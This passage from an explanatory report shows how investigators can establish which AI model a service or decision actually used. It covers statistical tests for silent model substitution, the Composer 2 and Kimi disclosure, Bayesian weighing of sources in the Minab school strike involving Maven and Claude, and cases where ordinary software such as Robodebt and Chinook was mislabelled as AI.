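Sometimes an investigator knows which model a company claims to provide and wants to check the claim. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. The paper studies APIs, which let one program send requests to another, and calls each pairing of a provider and a model an endpoint.

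In their basic test, they gave both the service and the reference copy 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles to continue, and collected about ten continuations of each fragment from both. They then took pairs of continuations of the same fragment and counted the positions at which both had the same character. The distance between the two sets is:

distance = average match within the reference set + average match within the service's set − 2 × average match between the sets

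If pairs match at 12 percent of positions both within and between the sets, the distance is zero. If pairs from different sets match at only 8 percent, the distance is 0.12 + 0.12 − 2 × 0.08 = 0.08. Chance alone produces small distances, so the researchers also drew both sets from the reference copy 1,000 times to see how large those distances could be. They concluded that a service differed from the reference copy if its distance would be rare among these draws.

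In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints from nine companies, all offering Meta's Llama models. They used a strict threshold of 1 percent and accepted either of two common numerical precisions. An endpoint failed only if it differed from both in at least half of ten repeated tests. Eleven of the 31 failed, and each test cost less than a dollar. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded the company and notes that it did not see the results before publication.

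A failure means that the answers differ, but the company may not have swapped the model. Many companies save money by storing a model's numbers less precisely, which is called quantization. Others may add a hidden watermark or get a setting wrong. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, and the distance for one of them was about as large as the distance between that Llama model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. But that endpoint's answers were less varied than the reference model's, which a different setting could explain.

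The equality test is poorly suited to a chatbot on an agency's website. A hidden system prompt changes the answers, so the chatbot would probably fail the test even if it used the claimed model. LLMmap was designed for that situation. The equality test works best when the investigator controls the prompt and the settings.

### Silent substitution in 2025 and 2026

Some resellers offer cheap access to well-known models, or sell it in countries where the official service is unavailable. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 endpoints from three such resellers in late 2025. LLMmap matched 11 of them to a model other than the one advertised. The researchers also ran LLMmap and the equality test on six endpoints whose models they knew. LLMmap wrongly failed endpoints serving the advertised model 3 percent of the time and missed 5 percent of the substitutions,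 while the equality test missed about 19 percent. If the 3 percent rate held for the resellers and all 24 endpoints had served the advertised model, LLMmap would have failed about one of them.

The identity of the substitute is less certain than the mismatch. Two resellers' "GPT-5" endpoints matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test. Such a small model would be expected to score much lower. The endpoints' signatures were also further from GLM-4-9B's than any official endpoint's signature was from its own model's. The resellers may have been using a model that was missing from the database.

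An audit that checks only a model's identity can also miss serious faults. All three resellers' Gemini-2.5-flash endpoints matched the right model, yet their accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37 percent, against 84 percent for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had switched off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money.

The rate of model substitution among these resellers is a poor guide to the rate among large vendors that sell directly to government offices. An LLMmap test is about 32 times as likely to fail when the model has been substituted as when it has not (95 percent versus 3 percent). If one such vendor in a hundred substituted models, a failed test would raise the probability of substitution from 1 percent to only about 24 percent.

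Swapping the model on only some requests is harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could mix answers from two models, or recognise test questions and send them to the model it promised. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) ask endpoints for random numbers or strings, because each model's attempts at randomness follow a characteristic pattern. They estimate the share of swapped requests with the same kind of correction used to estimate the share of AI-written documents from a detector's flags. When a substitute answered 30 percent of requests, their test detected it 85 percent of the time on average, among pairs of models different enough to tell apart. The test also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers offering the same model, because of differences in quantization and software.

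Much of the difficulty therefore comes from ordinary differences in settings among honest providers. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that once the researchers had set thresholds to tolerate these differences, two older methods, including an adapted version of the equality test, never detected a substitute model handling 10 percent of requests in its main tests with 200 requests. Its own method measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it, adjusts for settings that affect all the answers, and counts the answers that remain very surprising. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 7 percent of the time. In 13 of 16 trials it detected a 10 percent substitution at least 69 percent of the time, but in one trial with an older version of the same model it never did. Even perfect detection of a 10 percent substitution would establish only a 10 percent chance that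 the substitute had handled any given request.

### Composer 2 and Kimi

A product may also use several models as part of its normal operation. *SEAR* (2026) describes routers, programs that choose a model for each request according to cost and quality. A benefits office's assistant might send short questions to a cheap model and long case files to an expensive one. A tester who asks eight short questions would identify only the cheap model.

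Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new examples, makes it a matter of degree whether two models are the same. Gao and colleagues could detect fine-tuning after a single pass through 1,000 examples, so a fine-tuned model can fail a test of whether it is identical to its parent, the model it was trained from. Identifying the parent is harder. In *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), LLMmap ranked the correct parent first in only five of 22 cases and among the top three in 11.

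In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, released a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was based on another company's model. A developer known as Fynn noticed that responses from Cursor's API contained an internal identifier referring to Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, Moonshot's head of pretraining, Yulun Du, then examined Composer 2's tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces for the model. Du found it identical to Kimi's and concluded that Composer 2 was "almost certainly" a fine-tuned version of Moonshot's model.

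The identifier was strong evidence, since Cursor had no obvious reason to put a competitor's name in its own system. It could still have been a label left over from an experiment. The matching tokenizer made that less likely, but a company can reuse a tokenizer without reusing the model. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, settled the question by confirming that Composer 2 was built on Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). According to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, Moonshot said that Cursor had permission through a partnership with Fireworks AI, and a Cursor co-founder acknowledged that the launch post should have mentioned Kimi.

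Robinson also said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the Kimi base. That share doesn't show how much of the model's behaviour comes from Kimi. "Composer 2" and "a version of Kimi K2.5" are both accurate descriptions, and the more useful one depends on the question. An agency with a rule against Chinese models would need to know the parent model, while someone investigating an error in Composer's output would need to know the exact version of Composer.

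### Testing after the decision

Suppose the claimant's lawyer tests the benefits office's tool in October and finds that it gives higher scores to parents. The result is direct evidence only about October, because the supplier or the office may have changed the model, the prompt or the cut-off since her payment stopped in March.

Some systems disappear before anyone can test them again. By the time Zhang, Jiang and colleagues finished their paper, four of the 17 resellers they had identified had closed. Nobody can now repeat the Instacart test. Reporters could still run Rotterdam's model after the city paused it in 2021, because the city had kept the file. A commercial language model usually stays on the supplier's computers, so outsiders can't run an old version after the supplier withdraws it.

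Saved answers can partly make up for this. Gao and colleagues point out that their test can compare a service with its own earlier output, if someone saved enough of it. If a tester sent the same prompts in March and October and saved the answers, a clear difference would show that something in the service had changed. No difference would be weaker evidence that nothing had changed, since the test can miss small changes.

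The lawyer probably has no answers from March. She can ask for the supplier's release notes and the office's record of changes to its settings. If these records show the same version, prompt and cut-off in both months, the October test is good evidence of how the tool would have scored her client in March.

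## Combining the evidence: the Minab school strike

An outsider who can't get the server log usually has several weaker clues, such as a contract, a source inside the office and an official denial. To combine them, the outsider lists the possible explanations for the decision, judges how probable each clue would be under each explanation, and counts clues with a common origin only once. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in the invented benefits office example, but the same reasoning works without numbers for a real case, the American missile strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab.

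### Rival explanations for one stopped payment

The reporter wants to know whether the office's tool scored the claimant's claim before her payment stopped in March. If the tool did not, a nightly database match may have found wages she had not declared, or a caseworker may have read the file and acted without any software. If a branch employee tells the reporter that "the computer flagged her", the reporter estimates how likely an employee would be to say that under each explanation.

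| Explanation | Probability before the remark | Chance of the remark | Product | Probability after the remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool scored her claim | 20% | 60% | 12% | 60% |
| Only a database match flagged it | 30% | 25% | 7.5% | 37.5% |
| A caseworker acted without either | 50% | 1% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

The last column is each product divided by their total, 20 percent. The chance of the remark is 60 percent if the tool scored the claim and 10 percent (8 percent out of 80) if it did not, so the likelihood ratio is 6. Nearly all the remaining doubt comes from the possibility of a database match. A database match doesn't produce a score from 1 to 100, so the reporter should ask the insider what was on the screen.

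### Counting each source once

To combine this remark with other clues, the reporter starts from the same prior odds as before, 1 to 4. This time the claimant's letter has no unexplained code. The original contract still has a likelihood ratio of 1, but the reporter has found an amendment that extends the tool to some renewals, and the claimant's was a renewal. The reporter assigns likelihood ratios of 1.5 to the amendment and 6 to the insider's remark. The press office denies that the tool processed the claim. It would certainly deny this if the tool had not processed the claim, and would deny it four times in five if the tool had, because nobody there checks the logs. The denial therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.8.

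1/4 × 1.5 × 6 × 0.8 = 1.8

Odds of 1.8 to 1 are a probability of about 64 percent.

A second newspaper then runs the story after interviewing the same insider. If the reporter multiplies by 6 again, the odds rise to 10.8 to 1, or about 92 percent, although nobody has learned anything new about the claim. The reporter should instead ask how much more likely the second article is if the tool scored the claim than if it didn't, given that the insider has already talked. That ratio is close to 1, because a mistaken insider can repeat a story as easily as one who is right. If the second newspaper had checked something itself, such as the insider's staff pass, the ratio might be 1.2, which would raise the probability from 64 to about 68 percent.

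It can be hard to tell when sources share a common origin. For example, two caseworkers may seem like independent witnesses when both heard the story from the same team leader. Sources who disagree about details are more likely to have learned what they know separately, although at least one of them must be wrong about those details.

These ratios are guesses. If the insider's evidence gets a ratio of 3 instead of 6, the result falls to 47 percent, so the estimate depends mainly on how much the reporter trusts one person.

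### When missing evidence counts against a claim

Suppose the claimant gets the tool's log for March and her claim number is not in it. Suppose also that the log records 95 percent of the claims the tool scores. The chance of finding no entry is then 5 percent if the tool scored her claim and 100 percent if it did not. The odds that it scored her claim fall from 1.8 to 0.09, a probability of about 8 percent. But if the office deletes its log after 30 days and her request arrived in June, she would have found nothing in either case, and the odds stay at 1.8.

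Missing evidence therefore counts against a claim only if the evidence would probably exist if the claim were true, and if someone has looked where it would be. The second condition is usually not met for military targeting. The public has seen no log of what any software did with a particular target, but it would not see such a log even if one existed.

### The school and five ways it could have become a target

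On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) has identified at least 157 of the dead by name and counts 123 children, all aged 13 or younger. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, on land that had once been part of the base. The school was not hard to find, since it had its own website, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Air Force Times.

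Repeated sources have distorted even the death toll. In April the local prosecutor lowered the official count from 168 to 156, according to Airwars. A month later Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) still gave about 180. To check the prosecutor's list, Airwars looked for independent sources that named the same people.

The missile that hit the school was a Tomahawk, which only the United States was using in this war, though President Trump at first blamed Iran. There are five explanations worth comparing for how American forces came to hit a school.

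| Explanation | What one would expect to find if it were true |
|---|---|
| The missile was meant for the base and missed | No target list with the school building on it |
| People acted on an old record, without AI | An outdated label, and officers who failed to check it |
| Maven passed on the old record | The same outdated label, and a Maven entry or recommendation for the site |
| Maven's image recognition picked out the building | A recent image that the software had flagged, with no need for an old label |
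| Claude proposed the building | A prompt or summary naming the site, from before anyone else had proposed it |

"Maven" here means the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines military data and helps staff plan strikes. It is easy to confuse with Project Maven, the Pentagon programme whose algorithms featured in the dispute over the al-Rawi strike.

### Early March: AI in the campaign, and claims about Claude

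American officials, including Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, openly acknowledged using AI against Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. According to the international law site Völkerrechtsblog, the campaign reportedly struck nearly 2,000 targets in its first four days.

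Critics soon blamed AI for the strike on the school, and some blamed Claude in particular. The military had reportedly used Claude in the Maduro raid less than two months earlier, and Anthropic and the Pentagon were in a public dispute. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The school was hit that day, so people could easily assume that Claude had chosen it.

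That conclusion depends on a step that nobody had evidence for. Even if the figure is right, it describes a large group of targets, and the school may not have been among them. The military also had targets from before the war, so a strike on the first day was to be expected whether or not Claude had suggested anything. And "Claude suggested" may be a loose way of saying that Maven suggested the targets and Claude supplied some of the text.

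At this point, the evidence for acquisition and deployment was strong for Maven and fairly strong for Claude, which the Pentagon had on its classified systems in January. Case use was plausible for Maven because the campaign relied on it widely, but there was no direct evidence of case use for either system. The same was true of influence. On identity, the public knew the names of the two products but not which versions were involved.

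### March 11: an outdated label

The New York Times (2026) then reported on the military's preliminary inquiry. According to people briefed on it, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had passed Central Command a code that labelled the school building a military target. Officers at Central Command created the coordinates for the strike from this outdated data. Investigators did not yet know how the data had reached Central Command or whether the DIA had newer information.

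The newspaper studied satellite images and found that the fence between the school and the base was built between 2013 and 2016. Later images showed three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. When the DIA's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to check it against current imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Apparently someone skipped this check or did not look closely enough at the images.

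An outdated label is what one would expect if the strike began with an old record, whether people alone handled that record or Maven passed it on. It would be less likely if Maven's image recognition had picked out the building, because nobody would have needed the label. Claude is also an unlikely origin of the target, since the DIA's label already marked the building as military. The label is not evidence for the second explanation in the table over the third, or the reverse.

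The sources admitted American responsibility while the president was publicly suggesting otherwise, which makes them more credible on that point. Their statement about technology is harder to assess. Investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, and officials said that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. This is stronger evidence than Central Command's "no indication" in the al-Rawi case, because investigators had looked into the question. But the inquiry was less than two weeks old, and the officials were discussing what caused the error, so Maven could still have processed the target without causing it.

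The Times wrote that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. The article does not attribute this statement to anyone. If it is correct, the simplest version of the claim that Claude chose the school is false, but Claude could still have drawn attention to the site before an officer made it a target.

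The Washington Post published its own account the same day, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). One person familiar with the strike said that the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another knew of an arms depot target in the same area, but could not say whether the missile had gone astray or officials had mistaken the school for the depot. These people clearly did not all get their information from one briefing, so the Post's account is at least partly independent of the Times's. It also makes a stray missile less likely, because the first source said the building itself was an approved target. The accounts differ on what the military thought the building was, which is a good reason not to treat any single label as settled.

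Other reports added less. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cited two US officials familiar with the inquiry, and WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike* cited an official and a second person briefed on it. If these people were not the Times's sources, their accounts confirm that the inquiry had reached this preliminary finding and that the Times had not misunderstood its sources, but not that the finding was correct, because they were all describing the same inquiry. Two weeks later The Jerusalem Post repeated the finding and credited the Times, so its article has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

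On March 12, more than 120 House Democrats sent the Pentagon a letter asking whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. The public evidence did not settle the question. Acquisition and deployment were as well supported as before, and the Times had strengthened the evidence that Claude worked alongside Maven. It was still unproven that either system was used for this strike. The officials' remark made it less likely that the error originated with Maven or Claude, but gave little evidence about whether either had contributed to it. No one had publicly identified a version of either system.

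### March 18: "Humans — not AI"

A week later Semafor published Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, which cited former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign. They said the base would have been a "deliberate target", one that planners choose in advance. It had probably been on a list the US had built up over decades, which is maintained by Central Command and reviewed by military lawyers. Human reviewers recheck such targets in the last day or two before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for a computer-vision check that compares satellite images from different dates. Nobody could say whether anyone had asked for one at Minab.

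This supports the view that the target came from an old record. Albergotti also writes that the military's AI is mostly designed to help with unknown or moving targets, which makes it less likely that Maven discovered the building. But much of the article describes how such a target would normally reach the list. Former officials can reliably describe the normal procedure but may know nothing about what happened that morning.

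The title also claims more than the sources could show. Albergotti describes Maven as the military's core technology for planning strikes, and says it can suggest targets and help rank them. If planners handled the base in the usual way, the old record may well have passed through Maven before the strike. That would be case use, even if people made every mistake in the record. Claude's reported job was to scan and summarize documents for Maven, which may or may not have included something about Minab.

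Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. This is a fair point about what AI could do if someone asked it to check, but it is not evidence of what the software in use at the time did.

After this article, case use was somewhat more likely for Maven than it had been a week earlier, but no more likely for Claude. There was still no direct evidence of influence by either system, though the sources gave outsiders more reason to look for the original mistake in the database. The conclusions about acquisition, deployment and identity did not change.

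### May to July: officials and the supplier

On May 19 Admiral Cooper said that the full investigation was "coming to an end". By June the US had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the Guard Corps base, according to Airwars. The US came close to admitting that the missile was its own, but did not explain how the target was chosen.

Trump's remarks are of little use for either question. In late June he said he had not read the Pentagon's report and did not think the US was responsible, according to an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He therefore can't be a source for what the report contains.

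Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know how the military had used the company's models. This may well have been true, although it was also convenient for a company under criticism. A supplier often can't see what a customer does on classified systems, and Microsoft had the same difficulty with the Israeli military's data. Amodei would probably have said the same thing whether or not Claude had summarized a file on Minab, so his remark is little evidence either way. It is, however, a reason to be cautious about confident claims from people with even less access than he had.

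None of these statements changed the answer to any of the five questions, for Maven or for Claude.

### The analyst's note

According to The Decoder, the Los Angeles Times later reported that investigators had found two central failures. An intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and wrote a note about it, but nobody involved in the strike saw the note. The military's systems also did not exchange information with each other.

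The note strengthens the explanation that the strike began with an old record, and makes it more specific. In March it was possible that the US had never noticed the school's fence and playground. Now it seemed that someone had noticed at least some of the changes seven years earlier, but the information had stayed in the wrong database. Databases that don't share a note are ordinary software, not AI, but they can limit what an AI system or a reviewer sees.

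The report did not show whether Maven had processed the school as a target, but it gave a reason why Maven might have passed on the error if it had. If Maven drew on the database without the note, neither its ranking nor a summary by Claude could have reflected the note. This argument about influence is conditional and is not evidence that either system was used on the school. The report did not change the answers on acquisition, deployment and identity.

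### September 17: the UN mission

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds to believe", a lower standard than a criminal trial requires, that the US had committed a war crime at Minab. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), the mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", which means the missile had not strayed from the base. YAC News also reports that the school was hit twice, a short time apart, and that weapons specialists identified the munition as a Tomahawk.

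The mission found that US officers were reckless, meaning that they were aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian site and went ahead without enough checking. It did not find that they knew the building was a school. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, opens by saying that the US intentionally targeted a school building, which is accurate if it means that officers aimed at the building. According to a passage Anzalone quotes from the report, credible civil society organizations thought outdated intelligence and poor verification were the most likely explanation.

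These organizations may have relied partly on the March news reports, so their agreement may not be fully independent evidence. The mission also had its own evidence, which YAC News lists as interviews with 73 people, satellite images, videos, photographs, munitions analysis and official Iranian statements. But the interviews were for the whole report, which also covers Iran's violent crackdown on protesters. Such evidence is very good for establishing where missiles landed and what kind they were, but it can't show what an American officer saw on a screen. Gabor Rona, in Lawfare's *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

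According to the Reuters account in Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), the mission said that the US had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The New York Times had not mentioned a commander in March. Both accounts could be true if an old label marked the building as military and newer intelligence made it an urgent target. But if a recent tip triggered the strike, Semafor's picture of a target chosen long in advance would be incomplete, and Maven might have mattered more, since combining new intelligence with old records is one of its main uses.

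The Minab findings that Anzalone and Ynetnews describe concern verification, and neither account reports a finding that AI caused the strike. The finding of recklessness doesn't depend on whether it did, because officers who failed to check a target would be just as reckless whether a colleague or software had labeled it. The report made a stray missile very unlikely but left all five answers unchanged for both Maven and Claude.

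### Late September: what Maven recommended

Days later, Bloomberg described the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry, citing officials involved in it. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarizes the failures the investigators identified: outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Some analysts had noticed the changes at the school, but the main targeting database did not reflect them.

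This is the most important evidence on Maven so far. A recommendation for the site would be expected if Maven had passed on the old record, and surprising if people had worked without Maven. The officials were also closer to the inquiry than people who had only been briefed on it. But they were anonymous. They were also describing the same inquiry as the sources in March, so their account should replace the earlier ones where it is more complete, and should not be multiplied with them as if it came from a second investigation. The analyst's missed warning appears in both the Los Angeles Times and Bloomberg accounts, and should also count only once.

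In March, officials said technology was unlikely to have caused the error, but by September investigators reportedly listed reliance on AI among the failures. Both accounts may be right, since the error could have begun in a record that people failed to update, and reliance on AI could have made them less likely to catch it. If the accounts do conflict, different officials may have had different reasons to talk, since one who has promoted Maven would rather blame a database and one who manages analysts would rather blame Maven. The inquiry may also have learned more by September.

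The word "recommended" is also ambiguous. Maven might have used machine learning to rate the building as important, which would be a recommendation by AI in the sense used here. Or it might have sorted an existing list by fixed rules, which would be the output of an automated system but not of AI. It might also have put the site near the top or near the bottom of a very long list. Because Maven has several components, a recommendation from Maven is not evidence that Claude produced it.

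Maven's influence depends on what officers would have done without the recommendation. The building was apparently already on a target list, so they might have struck it anyway. But Maven could have moved it up the list for the first day, or made it look recently checked. With less time for each target, reviewers may also have relied more on the recommendation. All of this is plausible, but the public accounts don't show which of it happened.

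By late October 2026, the evidence supported these answers:

| Question | Maven | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Established | Established |
| Deployment | Established for the campaign | Well supported, as part of Maven |
| Case use | Well supported, but only by accounts of an unpublished inquiry | No direct evidence |
| Influence | Plausible, with its extent unknown | No direct evidence, and unlikely to be the origin of the target |
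| Identity | The product is known, but not its version or the component that made the recommendation | The model family is known, but not the version |

### Why "humans or AI" is a false choice

Some coverage has treated the strike as having a single cause. Semafor blames humans and not AI in its headline. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, blames AI instead, although the article also lists flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts.

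More than one of these failures may have been necessary for the strike. If someone had corrected the database, Maven would have been less likely to recommend the building. If Maven had not recommended it, officers might have chosen another target that day. If a reviewer had compared old and new images, the painted sports field would probably have raised doubts. These statements can all be true, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the blame belongs to AI, because the shares of the database, the software and the reviewers don't have to add up to 100.

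People also made the decisions that set up this chain. Another Lawfare article says the Pentagon hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm after a 2022 plan, which also included instructions to use AI tools to lower the risk. According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg, staffing cuts contributed to the strike. A commander who relies on software after losing the people who checked its output has made a human choice about AI, and neither half of the headline describes that choice well.

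The military may even have relied on AI too much in one step and too little in another. Software may have helped rank targets faster than people could review them, while nobody ran the image comparison that could have found the playground. After the strike, Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). These changes are weak evidence about the cause. An organization might add AI checks because earlier AI output had misled people, its human checks had failed, or it already wanted more AI.

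Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is very likely right, but his statement, like Cooper's similar answer during the war, doesn't establish how carefully that person checked the target.

### The inquiry and what it could settle

The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry on October 23, according to EconoTimes, five months after Cooper said it was nearly finished. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported on one attempt to get it released. The same month, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence.

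The delay is poor evidence that AI was to blame, because the Pentagon would have reasons to withhold an embarrassing report on the strike whether the fault lay with a database, an officer or a program. A selective release would be more revealing. If the Pentagon published everything except the pages on Maven, outsiders could infer that the inquiry had covered Maven, but not whether the finding was damaging.

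The target file could reveal much more than another anonymous account, since it should show who added the school building, when, and from which record. A log from Maven could show which component produced the recommendation and whether it came before or after officers selected the site. For Claude, investigators would need the model version and any prompts and summaries that mention the site. If staff followed the disclosure practice that Vice Admiral Whitworth described in 2025, any AI-generated documents behind the Minab strike may already be marked.

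## Common errors in both directions

Outsiders often credit AI with something it did not do or miss AI that was involved. In March 2026, some people blamed Claude for the Minab strike without evidence. The same month, Semafor ran a headline clearing AI of blame, six months before Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. The same causes recur, and one more question or search would often have prevented the error.

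### Ordinary software called AI

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme, begun in 2015, to recover supposed overpayments from people on welfare. After a royal commission reported on it in July 2023, RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down* offered journalists comments from "experts in AI bias". Information Age presented the scheme as a warning about automated and AI systems.

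Robodebt relied heavily on "income averaging", as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) explains. The scheme spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year and compared the result with the benefits they had received. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing for the other half and claims benefits. Her yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software would count A$1,000 of income in each fortnight when she earned nothing, and calculate that she owed money. An expert witness wrote in The Conversation that averaging suited students particularly badly, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

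Outsiders could have learned this before the royal commission, because the Commonwealth Ombudsman described the averaging in a public report in April 2017. When the commission's report came out, Anton van den Hengel, a professor of machine learning, said it stated clearly that no AI was involved, according to the Centre for Augmented Reasoning (2023). A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* wrote that Robodebt was "not technically an AI system". The commission may have added to the confusion by also discussing future programmes. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes its warning about the "speed and scale at which AI can be deployed". A reader could avoid the mistake by asking someone to write out the calculation, since a one-line formula in which an official chose every number isn't AI.

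A Canadian judge made a similar mistake. The immigration department, IRCC, developed a tool called Chinook in 2018 to help officers process a growing number of visa applications. It is built on Microsoft Excel, displays an applicant's details in columns, and offers standard reasons for refusal that an officer can adapt. In *Haghshenas*, a 2023 case, a man refused a work permit argued that the decision rested on "artificial intelligence generated by Microsoft". Justice Brown upheld the refusal but agreed that the decision "had input assembled by artificial intelligence". BC Injury Law's *Federal Court Greenlights Use of AI to Write Legal Decisions* reproduces the passage.

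That title goes further than the judge did, since nobody had established that AI wrote anything. *Aye-Aye to AI* (2023), a bulletin from the law firm Fasken, also adopted the label. Mondaq later described Chinook as a program designed by Microsoft, perhaps because it runs in a Microsoft product. In *CIMM* (2024), a briefing for Parliament, IRCC complained that several rulings had linked Chinook with AI although the department had repeatedly said that the tool contained none.

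A department's description of its own software is not conclusive, but the Federal Court (2024) had much more evidence than that in *Mehrara*. The applicants filed a 1,105-page affidavit, mostly documents about Chinook and related tools, and their lawyers questioned the visa officer under oath. Justice Battista concluded that Chinook was "in essence an information management system", at least in its current version, and found no evidence that its spreadsheets generated statistics of their own. The user manual describes what each part of the tool does, so it would have been a good place to check this earlier.

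### A UN report on drones in Libya

In late May 2021, news stories reported that a drone in Libya might have been the first to hunt down people without human control. They relied on a report that a UN panel of experts had published that March. The panel wrote that forces loyal to the Tripoli government had pursued a retreating army in 2020 with armed drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target and explodes. Rešlová reprints the passage in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

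According to the panel, these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" between the weapon and its operator. This describes a capability. The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had chosen a target by itself in any particular attack, or attribute any death to one. It listed the Kargu-2 alongside other weapons and wrote that the convoys were "remotely engaged" by drones "or" autonomous weapons. "Remotely engaged" would be an odd phrase for an attack without an operator.

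James Vincent of The Verge pointed out most of this within days, in an analysis that Rešlová also reprints. UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* identifies Zachary Kallenborn as one of the two writers who first reported on the passage. Kallenborn told Vincent that the panel "heavily implies" the use of machine learning. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, thought that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but that nobody could tell whether it had been.

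The Turkish denials do not settle the matter. The chief executive of STM, the drone's manufacturer, said that an operator presses a button to attack and can cancel, according to The EurAsian Times. But Bode and Watts (2023) found that STM had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" before the UN report came out. The Turkish official quoted in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* rejected the claim about Libya but conceded that "technologically, we can put this capability on the field". STM had a commercial reason to exaggerate the drone's autonomy when advertising it and a reason to play it down after the news stories.

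No evidence has since established which mode the operators used. Witnesses on the ground could not have told because, as Kallenborn says, a Kargu-2 looks the same in either mode. The launch settings or a record of the data link would be far more useful than witness accounts. A reader without access to those could still have avoided the error by checking which verbs in the passage described an event.

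### The tariff formula

On April 2, 2025, President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on dozens of countries. The government published its formula in Greek letters, but two of them stood for 4 and 0.25, which multiply to 1 and therefore have no effect. Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025) explains what remains:

rate = (imports from the country − exports to it) / imports from the country

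The White House then halved the result and set a minimum of 10 percent. If the US bought $100 billion of goods from a country and sold it $40 billion, the formula gave 60 percent and the tariff was 30 percent.

People soon noticed that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok would suggest much the same method when asked for an easy way to fix trade deficits. Fortune (2025) called White House use of AI the "best guess so far". An economist who edits an academic journal tweeted "Confirmed, ChatGPT", according to Futurism's *Trump Tariffs Show Signs of Being Written by AI*. The headline of Computing's *White House appears to use AI in tariff rate calculations* seems inconsistent with the article, which concedes that "we can't know".

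The chatbots' answers are weak evidence because a person could easily have thought of the same formula. Gizmodo also pointed out that chatbots imitate what people often post online. Suppose someone at the White House who asked a chatbot would have got this formula 90 percent of the time, and an adviser who wanted tariffs to close trade deficits would have reached it unaided 30 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is then only 3, so if the initial probability that officials had asked a chatbot was 10 percent, the match raises it to 25 percent.

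The testers' prompts also made a match more likely. Most asked for an "easy" method, which rules out complicated ones. The prompt Futurism quotes, from a cryptocurrency trader, told ChatGPT to set a minimum of 10 percent, so the 10 percent minimum in ChatGPT's answer came from the prompt. A fairer test would have used several prompts written by people who had not seen the White House's formula.

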